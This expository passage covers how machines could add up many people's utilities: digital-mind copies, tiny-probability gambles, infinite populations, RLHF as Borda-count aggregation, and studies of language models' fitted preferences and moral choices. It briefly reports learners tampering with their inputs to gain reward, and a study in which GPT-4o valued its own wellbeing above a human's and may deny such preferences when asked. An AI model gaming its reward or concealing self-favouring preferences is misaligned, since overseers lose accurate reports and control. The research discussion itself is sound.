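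Copying an agent can change the result even if no agent has an unusual mind. Suppose Ben is a digital mind and someone runs a second copy of him with the same utilities. This has the same effect as doubling his weight, so the machine picks Q over P by 20 to 12. Two copies of Ben, or even a million, are easy to imagine. Rescaling doesn't prevent the change, because each copy's utilities have an ordinary range.

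A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one being outweighing us with many beings doing so together. The distinction makes no difference to the sum, but it matters to Nozick's objection, which gets some of its force from the picture of a single individual prevailing over everyone else.

Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. They suggest that people who could duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. If we give each Ben a weight of 1/2, the machine returns to P, and nobody can gain influence by making copies. But Shulman and Bostrom also discuss the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. A weight of 1/2 for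 each Ben seems to violate this principle if the two Bens are different people.

Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, humans ought to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and perish if they are no longer useful. They prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. By the utilitarian standard, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. A machine that follows the sum rule would still reject the compromise, because it picks the option with the highest total, however small the difference. Shulman and Bostrom therefore defend the compromise on other grounds, such as the chance that utilitarianism is mistaken and the need to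 avoid conflict.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

An enormous utility can determine the machine's choice even when it will almost certainly never occur. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion units has an expected utility of 1,000, so it outweighs a certain gain of 999. If both gains are Ben's, the machine is only following his preferences, because utilities of that size mean that he would take the gamble. If the certain gain is Ann's, she gives up 999 units and Ben will almost certainly get nothing. The case for making her do so depends on how we compared her units with Ben's.

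Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, defend taking a small chance of a large benefit. They compare saving one person for certain with a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of 100, and all 1,000 people live if it is ball 1. Now suppose instead that each ball saves a different ten people. Everyone's chance is still 1 per cent, so nobody has a reason to mind the change, but ten people are now certain to live, which is better than one. This argument relies on Pareto indifference, and it is persuasive when the benefit is large because it goes to many people. It doesn't cover a single agent who might gain a billion units of utility, because we can't divide one agent's gain among the balls in the same way.

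Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give an example in which repeatedly choosing the higher expected value leaves almost no chance of getting anything. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and reduces the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting them is less than 1 in 10²¹.

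They prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Recklessness: for any certain gain and any probability above zero, there is a finite gain so large that the gamble on it is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the size of a gain can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

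If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the gain can always make up for a slight fall in probability. A series of such trades leads from a certain gain to an arbitrarily small chance of a much larger one, and transitivity then implies that the small chance is better than the certain gain.

The sum rule is transitive, so it must be reckless or timid. It is reckless if the total has no upper limit. Even if each person's utility is capped, the total has no upper limit when the number of people can grow without limit, because improving n lives counts n times as much as improving one life by the same amount.

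The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that we can stop using formal decision theory (rules like expected utility) when values are huge. This may be good advice for a person, but a machine built to follow the sum rule will keep following it unless its designers specify when it should stop and what it should do instead.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Some gambles have no finite expected utility at all. The best-known example is a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Someone flips a fair coin until it comes up heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. If the prizes are units of utility instead of dollars, the expected utility is

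1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows without limit. A machine that maximises expected utility will therefore prefer this gamble to any certain gain, although the gamble always pays a finite amount. Whatever a ticket turns out to have won, the machine would rather have a fresh ticket. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a version that always pays one unit more. It is presumably better, but its expected utility is infinite too, so the machine can't tell the two apart.

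In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) trace the trouble to preferences that violate Independence once we extend it to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. Beckstead and Thomas show that the trouble affects every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, unless the theory gives up the even more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is sure to be at least as good.

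Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, turns the St Petersburg gamble into a problem about adding people's utilities. Under the equal option, Ann and Bob both receive the same St Petersburg prize. Under the unequal option, a coin toss decides which of them gets twice that prize, and the other gets 2.

| Chance | Total under the equal option | Total under the unequal option |
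|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 1/4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 1/8 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 16 + 2 = 18 |
| … | … | … |

Under either option, Ann has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, and Bob has the same chances. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the options, so Pareto indifference requires the machine to be indifferent too. Yet the unequal option gives a total that is 2 units higher in every row. This could not happen if their expected utilities were finite, because the expected total would then be the sum of those utilities, which is the same under both options. Here they are infinite, so the expected total is infinite with or without the extra 2 units. The machine must either give up Pareto indifference or treat an option with a higher total in every case as no better.

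### Putting a limit on utility

Goodsell mentions that one way out is to suppose that there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. If the list of agents is fixed and each agent's utility is limited, every expected total is finite and the paradox cannot arise. Oesterheld suggests utilities between 0 and 1 for this reason, which equal-range rescaling produces. The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* adds that a bounded utility function protects an agent from people who try to extract money from it by promising enormous rewards.

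Designers then have to choose the limit. Suppose they cap each utility at some maximum. If the maximum is a billion, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units still beats a guaranteed 999. If it is a million, the same chance counts as only 1 unit, so the guaranteed 999 wins. But the machine then treats a million units and a billion as equal, so it wouldn't give up even one unit of Ann's utility to turn Ben's million into a billion for certain. Lowering the maximum makes the machine reject more long shots but also ignore more real gains. And if Ben's own utilities go above the maximum, capping them misrepresents his preferences between lotteries, as squaring Ann's did.

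A smooth limit has a similar drawback. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the limit, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra years, making the first toss better.

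Limiting each agent's utility still leaves the total unlimited if the number of agents can grow. Designers could instead limit the total by making each further unit count for less as the total approaches a ceiling. Like a concern for equality, this violates Pareto indifference. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between a coin toss that gives them either 10 each or 0 each and one that gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other. But the total is 20 or 0 in the first case and always 10 in the second, so a machine that limits the total this way would choose the second.

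A ceiling on the total also makes local decisions depend on distant places. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if other galaxies contain enough good lives to bring the total close to the ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would hardly count. A ceiling also doesn't rule out all bets on very unlikely possibilities. They imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the total is near its ceiling and nothing done now adds much. The machine may therefore prefer an action that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about the past is true to one that helps everyone if the theory is false.

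Another option is to have the machine ignore very small probabilities. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) shows how this can fail if the machine does it separately for each agent. Suppose a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake. If the machine rounds each person's one-in-a-million chance down to zero, it treats the lottery as worth nothing to any of them and adds nothing to the total, even though someone is certain to get the cake.

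### Infinitely many agents

According to *Infinite ethics* (Bostrom, 2016), modern cosmology suggests that the world may contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If so, the total includes an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad. Adding or removing a finite amount changes neither, so the sum rule seems to make a machine that can only make finite changes indifferent between all its actions.

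Even a finite total can be ambiguous. Suppose an action changes the utilities of infinitely many agents by 1, –1/2, 1/3, –1/4 and so on. In that order, the changes add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Now take the same changes in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

1 – 1/2 – 1/4 + 1/3 – 1/6 – 1/8 + …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves 1/2 – 1/4 + 1/6 – 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, or about 0.347. If another action would add 0.5, the machine chooses the first action when it adds the terms in their original order, but switches to the other action when it adds them in these groups.

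We can get any total we like by changing the order in which we add the gains and losses. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 5, we add gains until the running total passes 5, then losses until it falls below 5, then more gains, and so on. The changes shrink toward zero, so the running total settles at 5. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent, and this result is the Riemann series theorem. If the gains and the losses each add up to a finite amount, every order gives the same total.

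Oesterheld notes this problem in his own formula, which sums over infinitely many structures and time steps. To compare two histories, he proposes subtracting each term of one from the matching term of the other and checking whether the differences add up to more than zero, so neither history needs a total of its own. If the histories differ in only finitely many terms, the answer is clear and doesn't depend on the order of the terms. It is also clear if the gains add up to infinity and the losses to a finite amount, or the reverse. Hong and Russell describe a principle of this kind for people, which compares the total gain from switching to an outcome with the total gain from switching back. It doesn't rank the outcomes when both totals are infinite, as they are in the series above. Oesterheld says that histories without a clear answer are arguably incomparable, or approximately equally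 good.

Many decisions may not require adding up utility across an infinite world. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed. They leave unsolved some improbable physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects. A reckless machine can't dismiss these scenarios as improbable, because Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness, with some weak further assumptions, implies that any chance of an infinite gain is better than any certain finite gain.

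Comparing term by term also requires deciding which terms to match. Suppose there is one person at every positive, zero and negative whole-number level of wellbeing, and each lives at a place numbered with their level. Everyone then gains 1 unit and moves one place up. Everyone is better off if we match people, but nothing has changed if we match places, as Oesterheld does. Wilkinson (2020) explains in *Infinite aggregation* that we cannot consistently hold both that more value at every place makes a world better and that more value for every person does. Matching people also has a drawback. Askell (2018), in *Pareto principles in infinite ethics*, derives widespread incomparability between infinite worlds from the Pareto principle and three other conditions.

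Limiting each agent's utility does not solve the problem for infinite populations. Hong and Russell imagine a red team and a blue team, each divided into groups of 2, 16, 512 and ever more people. Someone flips a coin until it comes up heads. In the first game, a separate toss picks a team, and the number of flips determines which group in that team gets one cake per member. In the second game, the matching groups in both teams get cake, but each group needs one more flip than in the first game, so nobody gets any if the first flip is heads. A member of the first group has a 1/4 chance of cake in either game, a member of the second group 1/8, and so on, so everyone is indifferent between the games. But the first game always yields more cakes: 2 against 0 if heads comes on the first flip, 16 against 4 on the second, and 512 against 32 on the third. This is the same conflict that Ann and Bob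 faced, although nobody can gain more than one cake.

Weights can remove the conflict if they shrink fast enough. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agents' weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Then the total cannot exceed 1. Hong and Russell call this approach wildly unfair. If Ann is first on the list, a gain of 0.001 for her adds 0.0005 to the total. The infinitely many people from the twelfth onwards have a combined weight of about 0.00049, so raising all of them from the worst possible life to the best would add less. When the list follows the order of generations, the forum post *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* calls the result a "dictatorship of the present", because beyond some date changes in anyone's utility don't affect the ranking.

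## What do AI systems trained on many people's preferences add up?

The designers of the heart-allocation program chose how to combine 26 people's answers and explained their choice. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that a much larger class of AI systems is utilitarian even though no one chose to make them so. On her account, the mathematics of reinforcement learning brings in "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism".

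### Reward and utility

A reinforcement learner estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Roff compares this to a utilitarian who treats pleasure and pain as signals and chooses the act that leads to the most pleasure. She thinks the two also share problems. For example, some learning programs tamper with their own inputs to get more reward. Nozick described a human version of this, an "experience machine" that gives anyone who plugs in the best feelings possible.

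The comparison is a good one as far as maximising goes, but a utilitarian also adds across people. A typical learner maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This sum runs over moments in time. It is a sum over persons only if the designers make each reward a sum over persons. If the reward for choosing among P, Q, R and S is Ann's utility, the learner picks P or R. If the reward is the lower of Ann's and Ben's utilities, it picks S, and if the reward is their total, it picks P. The learning algorithm can be the same in all three cases.

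A program that only collects its own reward is closer to Gips's egoist, who counts nobody else. One of Roff's examples of act utilitarianism, a person who jumps a queue because their own time seems worth more, is also closer to egoism, because a utilitarian would count the time of everyone behind them too. Roff accepts much of this. She notes that a reinforcement learner is not social by nature, and she calls the design of the reward, including whether to count each individual's interests equally, a normative choice.

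### From many people's choices to one reward

Developers of language models often build the reward from people's choices between answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People see a request with two possible answers and pick the answer they prefer. Different people usually judge different pairs.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, assuming that the chance of someone picking X over Y is 1 / (1 + e^–(r(X) – r(Y))). It looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.
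3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, while keeping it close to the original model.

The formula in the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, and its S-shaped curve is called logistic. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 per cent. A lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent, and a lead of 4 to 98 per cent.

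This model suits one person whose choices are slightly random. When the choices come from many people, the program treats a disagreement between Ann and Ben as if one person had wavered. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical user". They show that direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains the language model without a separate reward model, leads to the same result in their setting.

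This procedure never requires anyone to decide how to weigh one person against another, and researchers rarely discuss the question. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Researchers are also replacing human judges with AI models, which makes it even less clear whose preferences the reward represents.

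### A majority with less at stake

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer X to answer Y by 2 units of utility, and the other 40 per cent prefer Y by 4 units. Assume that these units are comparable and that everyone chooses according to the logistic formula, with their own utilities in place of rewards:

| | The 60 per cent | The 40 per cent | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of X minus utility of Y | 2 | –4 | –0.4 on average |
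| Chance of picking X | 88.1% | 1.8% | 53.6% |

X's average utility is 0.4 lower than Y's, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. But X wins 53.6 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the program gives X a reward about 0.14 higher than Y's, and the language model learns to prefer X.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens. The minority has twice as much at stake, but that raises their chance of picking their favourite only from 88 to 98 per cent. If they had 400 units at stake instead of 4, they would pick Y practically every time, and X would still win 52.8 per cent of the comparisons.

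Dividing all the utilities by ten changes the result. The 60 per cent now pick X only 55 per cent of the time, and the other 40 per cent pick it 40 per cent of the time. X wins 49 per cent of the comparisons, so Y gets the higher reward, matching its higher average utility. This happens because the curve is almost straight near its middle, so the chance of picking an answer rises nearly in proportion to the gap in utility. We can therefore learn more about the strength of people's preferences from pooled choices when people choose less reliably.

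The logistic model also makes an interpersonal comparison. It measures a gap in utility by how consistently someone chooses, so a gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. As in Xing's model of limited attention, careless choices look like weak preferences. A program that had many independent answers from each person to the same question could at least estimate everyone's gap on this scale and average the gaps. But each person usually judges a pair at most once, and pooling discards who gave which answer.

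### The Borda count

The analysis of RLHF as a way of combining people's preferences goes back to *Distributional Preference Learning* by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), which credits a similar earlier result to Rajkumar and Agarwal. The 2023 paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but doesn't appear in the data, including who made the choice. In its model, each person always picks the answer they prefer. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the options, the fitted rewards rank options by their Borda count, a voting rule.

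Under the Borda count, an option gets a point from each person for every option it beats, and half a point for a tie. Ann and Ben would give the following points:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

So RLHF adds up ranks across people. We can think of this as another rescaling rule, which replaces each person's utility for an option with the share of the other options that the person ranks below it. Ben therefore gains nothing by multiplying his numbers by 100, and a utility monster has no more influence than anyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ignoring extreme preferences can be bad, but it can also be good, because catering to those who hold the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

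In one example of the harm that training on many people's preferences can do, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for university, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Suppose 80 per cent of the customers lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and the rest gain 20. Mentioning the grant would then raise average utility by 3.2, but answers that mention it would lose four out of five comparisons with answers that don't.

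Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from choices of this kind, even with unlimited data. The data would look the same if the low-income students gained only 2 units, but mentioning the grant would then lower the average. They also find that the fitted rewards rank options correctly if people's utilities differ from the average only by random amounts that follow the same pattern for every option, and the pattern is not too unusual. These conditions might hold for small differences in taste, but not for a grant that matters enormously to a few people.

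The Borda count also depends on which options people compare. If we add an option U, worth –1 to Ann and 7 to Ben, no sensible machine would choose it, because both of them prefer Q. But Q now gets an extra point from each of them, while P gets one only from Ann. The totals become 5 for Q and 4.5 for P, so Q wins, although P still has the higher total utility. Whoever decides which answers people compare can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's preferences.

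People who give feedback can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. On the original list, Ben can claim to like S best and Q second. S then gets 4 points and beats P, so Ben gets an option he values at 6 instead of 1.

The same analysis applies when one dataset mixes two sets of instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, people chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

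Their remedy is to estimate a range of utilities for each answer instead of one number. A designer can then score an answer by a utility near the bottom of its range. In one version, this cut the rate of harmful preferences from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent without reducing accuracy in judging helpfulness. This is closer to Rawls's rule than to the sum rule, because an answer that most people like gets a low score if a few would find it terrible.

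### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the lost utility with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve by the average utility that the trained model achieves, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that training loses none of the achievable average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose up to half.

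In their setting, everyone has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and picks X over Y with probability

1 / (1 + e^–β(u(X) – u(Y)))

The number β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is about 4.6, a person picks an answer worth 1 to them over one worth 0 in 99 per cent of cases. The number of people giving comparisons can grow without limit, but each person gives only a few.

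Utilities must lie between 0 and 1, which fixes their scale. This is looser than equal-range rescaling, since someone who hardly cares which answer is given can have utilities that all lie between 0.4 and 0.5. But Gölz and colleagues assume that a gain of 0.1 means the same for everyone, and that everyone has the same β. Distortion therefore measures how far a method falls short of a predefined total.

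Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 4.6 and about 19 per cent of people give answer X a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The rest give X a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every comparison splits evenly and no method can tell X from the others. Yet the average utility is 0.19 for X and 0.08 for each of the other answers. If there are many answers, a method can only guess, and it will almost certainly miss X and lose more than half of the highest possible average utility.

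The best method they study is Nash learning from human feedback. It doesn't fit a single reward. Instead, it estimates how often people pick each answer over each other answer, then looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of the comparisons. (Like Nash voting, it takes its name from the Nash equilibrium.) Its distortion is never more than

(β/2) × (1 + e^–β) / (1 – e^–β)

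which is about 2.3 when β is 4.6. Nash learning therefore achieves at least 43 per cent of the best possible average utility. The proof relies on the fact that the mix of answers wins at least half of its comparisons against the one with the highest average utility. If its own average were too low, it couldn't win that often. This guarantee doesn't make Nash learning a sum rule, though. In the example with the 60 and 40 per cent, it would still pick X.

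For RLHF, the corresponding upper bound is the square of that number, about 5.5, and it holds only if there is no limit on how far training can move the language model from the original. As β grows, RLHF's distortion becomes at least about twice that of Nash learning.

RLHF can do much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Suppose 95 per cent of people value answers A, B and C at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 5 per cent value them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and one of the other two. With β at 4.6, A wins about 5.1 per cent of its comparisons with C, and B wins 5.9 per cent, mainly because the minority almost always picks B. RLHF therefore gives B a higher reward than A, although A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.05. This does no harm if the model can learn to give C, but if the original model almost never gives C, a model kept close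 to it has to choose between A and B, and RLHF makes it choose B.

Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can have no limit, even for a fixed β. These are worst cases, so we can infer little from them about how much a typical chatbot loses. The exponential example also depends on people comparing answers that the original model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the original model itself.

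The same mathematics applies to rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. The top model may therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking depends on which models users compare.

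### Trade-offs between people's lives

A reward model doesn't show how the finished language model would weigh one person against another. Mazeika and colleagues tried to infer this from models' choices. Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of question as in their survey of 500 outcomes, but varied a number in each outcome, such as how many lives are saved in a given country. For each country, they fitted the curve

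U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives, and then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. They concluded that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. In a similar test with years of healthy life, it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny having such preferences when someone asks directly.

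The curve strongly affects these figures. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b's. When d is 2.3, the rate is about 10 to 1 if a is 1, and about 100 to 1 if a is 0.5. So the method can yield a very large exchange rate when a model's utilities depend little on the number of lives and slightly favour one country.

The fitted curve gives less weight to each additional life, so it isn't a sum over persons either. Going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. If each life counted equally, saving 100 lives would be ten times as good as saving 10. If we treat the curve as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, saving 10 lives for certain has the same expected utility as an even chance of saving 1 or 100. A machine that added up lives would take the gamble, which saves 50.5 lives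 on average.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the unequal values came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, first on a four-point scale with no neutral answer and then on a five-point scale that included one. The model again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale.

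This is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4o would give up ten American lives for one Japanese life. A consistent agent with that preference would not call the lives equal when given that option. The original question also describes the two options as observations about the world and asks which implied state of the world the model prefers, so the answer may depend on what else the model infers from each observation. Still, some real decisions have no neutral option. If two patients need the only ventilator and the model always breaks the tie in favour of the same nationality, the effect on patients is the same as if it valued them unequally.

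Some newer models also treat groups unequally. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how often a model's decisions in moral dilemmas favoured a member of a given group, minus how often they went against that member. When the dilemmas didn't state any consequences, DeepSeek V3.2 scored –15.8 percentage points for Hispanic people and +3.5 for Muslims, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored –4.1 and +7.3. Gemma 2, a small older model from Google, scored zero for every group. If these decisions amount to weights on people, the weights depend on which company's model someone uses.

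### Is there one utility function to find?

All of this assumes that a language model has something like a single utility function. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, but the paper also reported a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that, on open-ended questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

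In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that one can nearly always fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so a good fit proves little. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' survey, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one when the alternative is the same.

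On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed this test. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better in both cases. This counts against Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models grow, though Ajayi and colleagues caution that small models often learn from larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to study. The models could tell which versions were better, ordering them correctly about 97 per cent of the time in direct comparisons.

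The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Most sequences rose overall, and a steadily rising curve fitted them well. Utilities this rough might be good enough when one option is far better than another, but they would be less useful in a close decision like the one between P and Q, where moving 3 per cent of the total weight changes the result.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that random variation doesn't explain the inconsistencies. A single ranking of the options plus random noise could not produce the observed choices for any model or dataset in the study, even when the prompt and the order of the options were fixed. Several rankings together predict the choices better. A group of people who disagree would produce choices of this kind, as did the three agents whose majority preferred Y to X, Z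 to Y and X to Z. This doesn't show that a language model contains the preferences of the people who trained it, but someone who adds "the model's utility" to a total may be adding an average of several conflicting rankings.

The same problem affects machines that ask a language model what Ann and Ben want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If Ann would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, she should accept the second plus 10 dollars in place of the first. The models' estimates broke rules of this kind so often that no single utility function could represent them. A machine using such estimates could calculate different totals for the same option, depending on which questions it asked.

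### When models divide scarce resources

Given weights and comparable utilities, a machine that follows the sum rule gives a scarce treatment to whoever gains most from it. Language models tend to choose differently. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics, which include benefiting patients, avoiding harm and justice. All 11 chose justice most often, which in these cases meant distributing resources equally. They differed more in how they weighed benefit against harm. Equal distribution can disadvantage people with rare diseases, because they are few but may need much more care than others.

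*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models similarly favoured fair procedures. They were about as accurate as people at judging who was morally responsible for a situation, but they refused to use that judgement when deciding who received scarce medical resources. More time to reason strengthened this refusal, so it was probably not a mistake that further reasoning would correct.

A utilitarian might also ignore responsibility, since the sum rule counts only what each patient would gain. But the preference for equal distribution conflicts with the sum rule whenever one patient would gain much more than another. So a hospital can't get the highest total benefit just by asking one of these models to be fair or to do what is best.

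## What limits can be put on the sum, and who has to choose them?

A hospital that gives its machine the sum rule may still want to forbid some ways of reaching a high total. If five patients each need a different organ, the highest total might come from killing a healthy visitor and using his organs to save them. The designers can change what goes into the sum, by leaving out some preferences or giving extra weight to the people who are worst off. They can also impose a constraint, a condition that every action must meet regardless of its total. The machine then chooses the action with the highest total among those that meet the constraint.

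### Rights that no total overrides

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) describe a decision process that can include such rights. The machine works out which features of each option matter morally, uses them to decide which options are permissible, and only then chooses. The second step rules out killing the visitor, so that option's total utility doesn't affect the choice. If no option is permissible, the machine needs a fallback, such as taking the least objectionable option, asking a human or putting off the decision.

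The argument for the constraint is that the visitor has a claim not to be killed, which larger gains to other people do not cancel. Cases like this led the designers of Jeremy to give up Bentham's theory. A utilitarian can reply that the killing would not maximise the total, because people would stay away from hospitals that did such things. A machine that judged each case separately would also make fatal mistakes, so a firm ban may produce a higher total over the years. Philosophers call this kind of view rule utilitarianism, and Harsanyi came to favour it. These utilitarian reasons for the ban would disappear if the machine became very accurate and could keep its actions secret, but the visitor's claim would be as strong as before.

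Other rights let people decide some matters for themselves. Sen turned this idea into a formal condition in 1970 and called it liberalism. In an example from Baum and Slavkovik, someone who thinks nudity is wrong wants their phone to block nude images. A phone that followed the average view of all users would take that decision away from them.

Sen also showed that such rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. In a version of his example, Ann disapproves of a book and doesn't want to read it, but she would rather read it than have Ben enjoy it. Ben would like to read the book, but he would rather make Ann read it.

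| | Nobody reads it | Ann reads it | Ben reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 6 |

The sum rule makes Ann read the book. If Ann and Ben each have the right to decide whether they read it, Ann won't and Ben will, although both would prefer that Ann read it instead of Ben. A designer who gives people such rights has to either accept that the machine will sometimes take a Pareto-dominated option or let them trade their rights away.

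### Preferences that do not count

The conflict arises because Ann and Ben have strong preferences about what the other reads. Harsanyi thought that a utilitarian should leave hostile preferences about other people, such as those arising from malice, envy and sadism, out of the sum. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person doesn't require us to help them hurt another.

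Suppose Ben comes to hate Ann, and his utility for Q rises from 10 to 12 because Q is her worst option. Q then beats P 12 to 11. If the machine leaves out the 2 units of spite, P wins again. Bentham counted cruel pleasures along with all others, and with enough spectators these can outweigh the victim's suffering. If a million people each gain 0.001 from watching a cruel show, their gains add up to 1,000, more than a victim's loss of 900. A utilitarian who follows Bentham can reply that the victim's suffering will nearly always be greater.

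To leave out spite, the machine has to know how much of it there is. Ben's choices between lotteries show that his utility for Q is 12, but not how much of that comes from hating Ann. The machine could ask him how he would rank the options if they had no effect on her, but he would have a reason to lie.

Ng would ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, where it makes people's preferences differ from what is good for them. One reason to leave out kindness is that counting it means counting some people's welfare several times. Suppose ten friends each add half of Cat's utility to their own. Every unit Cat gains then adds 6 units to the total, so the machine favours people with many friends over lonely ones. However, leaving out kindness also removes the weight that parents' care gives to children whom the machine doesn't otherwise count.

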